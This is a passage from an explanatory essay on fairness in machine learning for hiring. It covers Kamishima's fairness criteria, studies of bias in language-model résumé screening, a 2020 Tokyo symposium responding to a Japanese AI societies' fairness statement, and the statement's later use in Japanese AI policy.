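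Mullainathan compares the résumé study with the medical software that used spending as a proxy for illness. The résumé study took months of faxing and waiting for phone calls, and even then the researchers could not tell which firms were at fault. With the software, he and his colleagues examined what it would do with hundreds of thousands of patients. They then built a prototype of a fairer version, as did the manufacturer. By contrast, training people out of their unconscious biases appears to have a modest effect at best.

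Kamishima's tutorial gives another example, in which researchers tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. IBM changed its training data and algorithm, and the error rate for darker-skinned women fell to 3.5% before the researchers had presented their findings, which is probably faster than a company could improve its interviewers.

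Researchers can make such corrections at three stages. They can alter the data before training, alter the training itself, or adjust the finished model's output. Kamishima's own method, from 2012, belongs to the second group. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. His version minimises

prediction error + η × I(Y; S)

where I(Y; S), the mutual information, measures how much a person's predicted outcome reveals about his or her group. It is zero under statistical parity. The number η, which a human sets, determines how much accuracy the model may give up to get there. (The full formula has a further term, which discourages overfitting.)

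The argument depends on several things that are often missing, including an agreed criterion and access to the model and the data. Kamishima says only that researchers can build an algorithm to meet a criterion once people have chosen one, and η has no correct value. An outsider who suspects a hiring program of being unfair cannot run hundreds of thousands of queries on it without the owner's permission, and may not know the applicants' race. Mullainathan acknowledges this and wants companies to store the data they use to build and test their algorithms. He also wants a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to examine them, but writes that such regulation does not yet exist.

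The operator also has to want the correction. The medical manufacturer had not meant to discriminate, and it cooperated. But Ohsawa had announced that his company would not interview Chinese applicants, and adjusting η does not help with an employer who intends to discriminate. Even a willing company may fail, as Amazon did with its recruiting models. Algorithms are probably easier to correct than people when the fault is known and the owner cooperates. At the 2019 conference session, someone asked who would check for fairness, and the speaker had not seen anyone discuss the question.

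### Language models as recruiters

Research on the older criteria continues in Japan. Kamishima's *Fairness-aware Machine Learning* (2025) surveys the causes of unfairness, the formal criteria, and the methods for detecting and reducing it. The University of Tsukuba (2025) announced that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted a paper by Kazuto Fukuchi on statistical parity for models that predict a quantity, such as a salary. Fukuchi adjusts the output of a trained model to satisfy statistical parity and works out how accurate the result can be.

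Most of this work assumes a model built for a single task, with known inputs and a defined outcome. Employers now also use large language models, which are general-purpose systems trained on vast amounts of text, to read résumés. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that the older frameworks do not carry over to these models. Developers cannot remove race or gender from that much unstructured text. A model with countless uses would have to meet different requirements in each, and a system made of several fair components may still be unfair as a whole. This rules out certifying a language model as fair in general, but an employer can still test one for a particular task.

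Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did so by repeating the résumé experiment on 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, and answered yes or no to an interview. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or a preference for black names, of up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers first overcorrected when training bias out of the models, then came closer to neutral. The results from OpenAI's models fit this explanation, but the study did not test the cause. If they are right, developers could indeed change the models easily, but had trouble changing them by the right amount.

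An employer that checks only who gets an interview could miss a bias in pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,484 résumés in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills, and asked for a salary estimate. Every model gave higher estimates for the male versions, by between 1% and 3%. Part of the gap came from wording, since the men's versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the women's used adjectives like "empathetic". When 300 résumés had identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert.

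Telling a model to be fair is also not enough. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female candidates. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) takes a more mathematical approach, which aims to correct the language model's answers afterwards without changing the model itself. This suits employers who rent a model and cannot retrain it.

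These résumé tests avoid the impossibility result because the researchers give both groups the same qualifications, which makes the base rates equal. A gap in callbacks then violates both statistical parity and equalised odds. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) adds pairs in which one candidate is clearly better. It checks whether the model overrates the weaker candidates in these pairs equally often in each group, and compares selection rates for equally good candidates. But real applicants are not matched in this way, so an employer whose applicant groups have different base rates still has to choose a criterion, however good the language model is.

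## How the statement was received and what followed

The three issuers ended their statement by promising to discuss fairness with more people outside their field. A month later, on the evening of 9 January 2020, they held a public symposium at Hitotsubashi Hall in Tokyo. Admission was free, nobody had to register, and anyone could submit comments and questions online beforehand. More than 300 people took part, many of them from companies, according to Ema's report for JSAI.

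In the JSAI programme, the issuers list 21 supporters of the event, who did not necessarily agree with every line of the statement. They include learned societies for statistics, social psychology, applied philosophy, and law and economics, as well as the IEEE initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the issuers had cited. No organisation on the list specifically represents job applicants, employees or foreign residents, who have the most to lose from an unfair hiring program.

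Most of what we know about the discussion comes from the organisers. Ema wrote the event report, spoke on the panel and was a member of JSAI's Ethics Committee. She records no objection to the statement, but an organiser would be unlikely to report one.

The issuers' representatives spoke first that evening. Hideaki Takeda warned of misunderstandings about machine learning and described JSAI's ethical guidelines, and Fuyuki Ishikawa said fairness was part of the developer's job. Kashima, for the IEICE group, proposed that researchers discuss fairness while they develop the technology.

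### Sakura's case for leaving fairness to people

Toshihiro Kamishima gave the technical talk. The next speaker, Osamu Sakura, worked in the same University of Tokyo faculty as Ohsawa, whom the university dismissed six days later. Sakura asked whether machine learning could match the way people think as members of a community, and his slides did not mention Ohsawa's case.

Sakura's slides include a well-known puzzle. Four cards show A, T, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to pick the two cards that must be turned over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but few people get this right. Sakura then changed the cards to beer, cola, 25 and 18, and the rule to a minimum drinking age of 20. Most people correctly choose the beer and the 18 in this version, although the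 logic is identical. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby explain the difference by an evolved ability to spot people who cheat on social rules. Sakura noted that this explanation is disputed.

He concluded that departing from strict logic is not a weakness in human thinking. People evolved in communities that shared childcare, divided work, returned favours and distinguished insiders from outsiders, and their judgement is suited to keeping such communities running. He thought a machine might learn some of this from statistics, but only with difficulty.

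Sakura gave the example of a road with a limit of 40 km/h where cars may typically travel at about 50. Nobody decided on the extra 10, which emerges from what all the drivers do. A program could learn it in theory, but Sakura doubted that anyone could collect the necessary data, or that there would be much demand for a self-driving car that speeds. He also imagined himself, a Japanese man, saying that "the Japanese are liars". Taken literally, the remark undermines itself, but listeners don't notice because they silently adjust whom "the Japanese" covers. Sakura expected machine learning to struggle with this adjustment, though he allowed that a program might imitate it convincingly. Language models now respond sensibly to such remarks, so the example leaves only his question of whether the program has understood anything.

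Sakura wanted designers to decide deliberately which judgements to give to machines and which to keep for people. He argued that only people should make judgements about discrimination and fairness, at least for now, because they are better at it. This is stricter than the statement, which accepted the use of machine learning to assist human decisions. It is also in tension with Kamishima's argument, in the preceding talk, that a biased algorithm is easier to correct than a biased person.

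Sakura's own list of evolved traits weakens his argument. It includes distinguishing insiders from outsiders, which may have helped communities to survive but is also what an employer does when he refuses to interview Chinese applicants. The American résumé experiment gives little reason to trust unaided human judgement in hiring. Sakura is more convincing on who should decide what fairness requires than on who should check whether an employer has achieved it.

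### Ema and the panel

Ema's own talk was about the many statements of AI principles that companies, universities, charities and international bodies had helped to produce since 2016. Such principles are easy to agree on one at a time, but they can conflict in use, as in her examples of privacy against safety and fairness against accuracy. Ema proposed discussing values with many different kinds of people. This would help a company see whom its choice affects, though the company would still have to choose between the conflicting principles.

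Hiroshi Nakagawa of the research institute RIKEN then chaired a discussion with the three speakers, using comments from the public. They began with two Japanese words that English speakers might both translate as "fair". The panel took *kōhei* (公平), which Ema translates as "fairness", to mean the absence of bias, and *kōsei* (公正), which she translates as "equity", to involve a judgement about what is right. If an employer interviews every applicant at six in the evening, it treats them all alike, so the arrangement is *kōhei*. Whether it is also *kōsei* depends on whether one thinks the employer should make allowances for applicants who have to look after small children at that hour.

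The issuers had not kept to this distinction. They used *kōhei* throughout the Japanese text, but also wrote that nobody can discuss what is *kōhei* without discussing society's values. By the panel's definitions, part of the statement is therefore about *kōsei*. The difference matters in practice because an engineer can test a model for a defined bias but cannot test whether the definition was the right one.

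The panel also observed that the most pressing form of discrimination varies by country. Age or gender may matter more than race in some countries and less in others, and a problem can be serious even if no law or policy covers it. Ema's summary of this exchange mentions gender, race, religion and age, but not nationality, the trait at issue in the Ohsawa case.

Someone then asked how researchers and companies should deal with fairness when they build a particular service, and the panel discussed whether to aim for a fair process or a fair result. A fair process can easily produce an unequal result. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company that accepts everyone with ten years' unbroken experience, which 60 of the men and 30 of the women have. The company treats men and women with the same record alike, but it accepts twice as many men. To accept equal numbers, it would have to treat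 some men and women with the same record differently. Ema does not report that the panel preferred either approach.

Her account of the trolley problem suggests another way to deal with such conflicts. In this thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. It is now a standard puzzle about self-driving cars, but some engineers think a design that allows the dilemma to arise is a bad design. In the hiring example, the company might ask whether the job needs ten *unbroken* years. If the requirement mainly excludes women who took time off to have children, and is irrelevant to the work, dropping it could narrow the gap without separate standards for men and women. This won't always work, because some requirements are necessary and some gaps begin long before anyone applies for a job.

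The panel concluded that the conversation should continue. Ema added that it needed to include companies' lawyers, public relations departments and sales staff, as well as the people who use the systems.

### Who used the statement afterwards

RIKEN AIP (2020), the institute's centre for AI research, posted a short notice about the symposium on 18 February. Nakagawa, Sakura and Ema all had positions at the centre, which was also one of the 21 supporters, so the notice isn't evidence of outside interest. Searches for the statement by title turn up no press coverage or published criticism, but the lack of criticism doesn't show that readers approved of it.

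The clearest later use of the statement came from the same centre almost four years later, about a year after ChatGPT's release. On 25 November 2023, Naonori Ueda of RIKEN AIP spoke about fairness in AI at a public symposium of the Science Council of Japan on philosophy, aesthetics, ethics and religious studies in the age of AI. Ueda's slides reproduce the statement's two points and the text under each.

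Ueda quoted the statement and wrote in his summary that AI is nothing more than a tool and that people can introduce discrimination when they collect data, design algorithms or operate the finished system. He named design as well as use, which the issuers' wording did not. However, he also wrote "AI (machine learning)", which merges two terms that the issuers had distinguished in a footnote.

He was more pessimistic than they were about technical remedies. He argued that prejudice in society creates discriminatory AI, rather than AI creating discrimination, so the problem will be hard to eradicate without changing individuals. One of his examples is translation from Turkish, which has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". A program translating into English has to pick one, and its choice varies with the occupation in the sentence. Social prejudice explains this case well, but it works less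 well as an explanation when the fault lies in a technical choice, such as using the cost of medical care to measure illness.

Ueda also turned something close to the panel's question about process and result into mathematics. He distinguished group fairness, which is statistical parity under another name, from individual fairness. If X stands for everything the model knows about an applicant apart from the group S, individual fairness requires

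P(Ŷ | S, X=x) = P(Ŷ | X=x), for every set of details x

In other words, once the model has an applicant's other details, adding the applicant's group makes no difference. The company that asks for ten unbroken years satisfies the individual condition but fails the group condition, because it accepts 60% of the men and 30% of the women.

Ueda stressed that it matters whether X is statistically independent of S. If it is, a model that is fair to individuals will also be fair to groups, because the details it uses are distributed the same way in every group. In the example, unbroken experience is twice as common among men as among women, so a model can be fair to individuals without being fair to groups. Real applications contain many details that differ between groups in this way.

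### What the societies published next

JSAI published a message about large generative models, the technology behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2023. As in 2019, it named a particular technology in the title instead of AI in general. Its fortieth-anniversary recommendations are dated 13 June 2026 in its list of notices, three days after the ceremony scheduled in the programme of *The 40th Annual Conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2026* (2026). The other notices on the list, which begins in August 2021, concern a prize for work on the ethical, legal and social side of AI, a symposium on creativity and copyright, and conference sessions, and none of them has fairness in its title.

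The IEICE, the parent body of another issuer, also responded to generative AI, in Kawazoe's (2023) *President's statement*, which made four points. He opposed an unthinking halt to research and told researchers to check their training data for legal and ethical problems. He left the use of trained models to "social and policy discussions", and offered the institute's technical expertise when a model's output goes against social consensus. As in the 2019 statement, society sets the aims and engineers help to meet them. But he did not call AI a tool or mention fairness in any of the four points.

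In his 2026 inaugural address, published in JSAI's outline of the society, president Yoichi Motomura called for the "democratization of AI", meaning that anyone, not only experts, should be able to use it. He also considers diversity and inclusivity increasingly important. The issuers of the 2019 statement had cited diversity and inclusion too, but as a principle for society's use of technology, whereas Motomura is writing mainly about the people who work with AI and join JSAI.

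Yoshinobu Kano, the new editor of the society's *Transactions*, comes closer to questioning the idea that AI only assists. He reports that programs competing to answer bar examination questions are approaching the maximum score on the multiple-choice part. He thinks society might come to demand the automation of judicial processes, a task that Sakura wanted to keep for people. Kano doesn't recommend this, and he insists that researchers must be able to explain why a system produces a given result.

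The tool claim was therefore still in use in late 2023, at least at RIKEN. In their addresses, Motomura and Kano neither repeat it nor mention fairness. This does not show that JSAI has abandoned either idea, since such addresses are mostly about running a society and its journals.

Takahashi, in *AI Safety Discussions*, analysed the titles of 1,302 papers that JSAI's journal published from 2001 to 2025, and found terms related to AI safety in only 14, or about 1%. This is a rough measure of interest, because titles may not reflect all that a paper covers, and work on fairness need not use the vocabulary of safety. Japanese researchers also publish on fairness elsewhere, often at international conferences. Still, the count provides no evidence that ethical questions became a major theme of the journal after the statement.

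### Fairness in Japan's current rules

Japan passed an AI law in 2025 and also has voluntary guidelines for businesses. The law is chiefly meant to promote the development and use of AI and has no penalties of its own for an unfair model. The guidelines deal with fairness more directly. They include it among their general principles and contain the note on removing race and gender that Kamishima criticised. The statement may have contributed to the discussion behind these rules, but there is no documented link. The Cabinet Office had already included fairness in its own AI principles nine months before the statement, so the government didn't need the statement as a source for the principle. A government panel met on 26 October 2026 and is moving towards a working group to discuss revising the law, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) ("Government AI strategy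 panel presents a draft vision for 2030").
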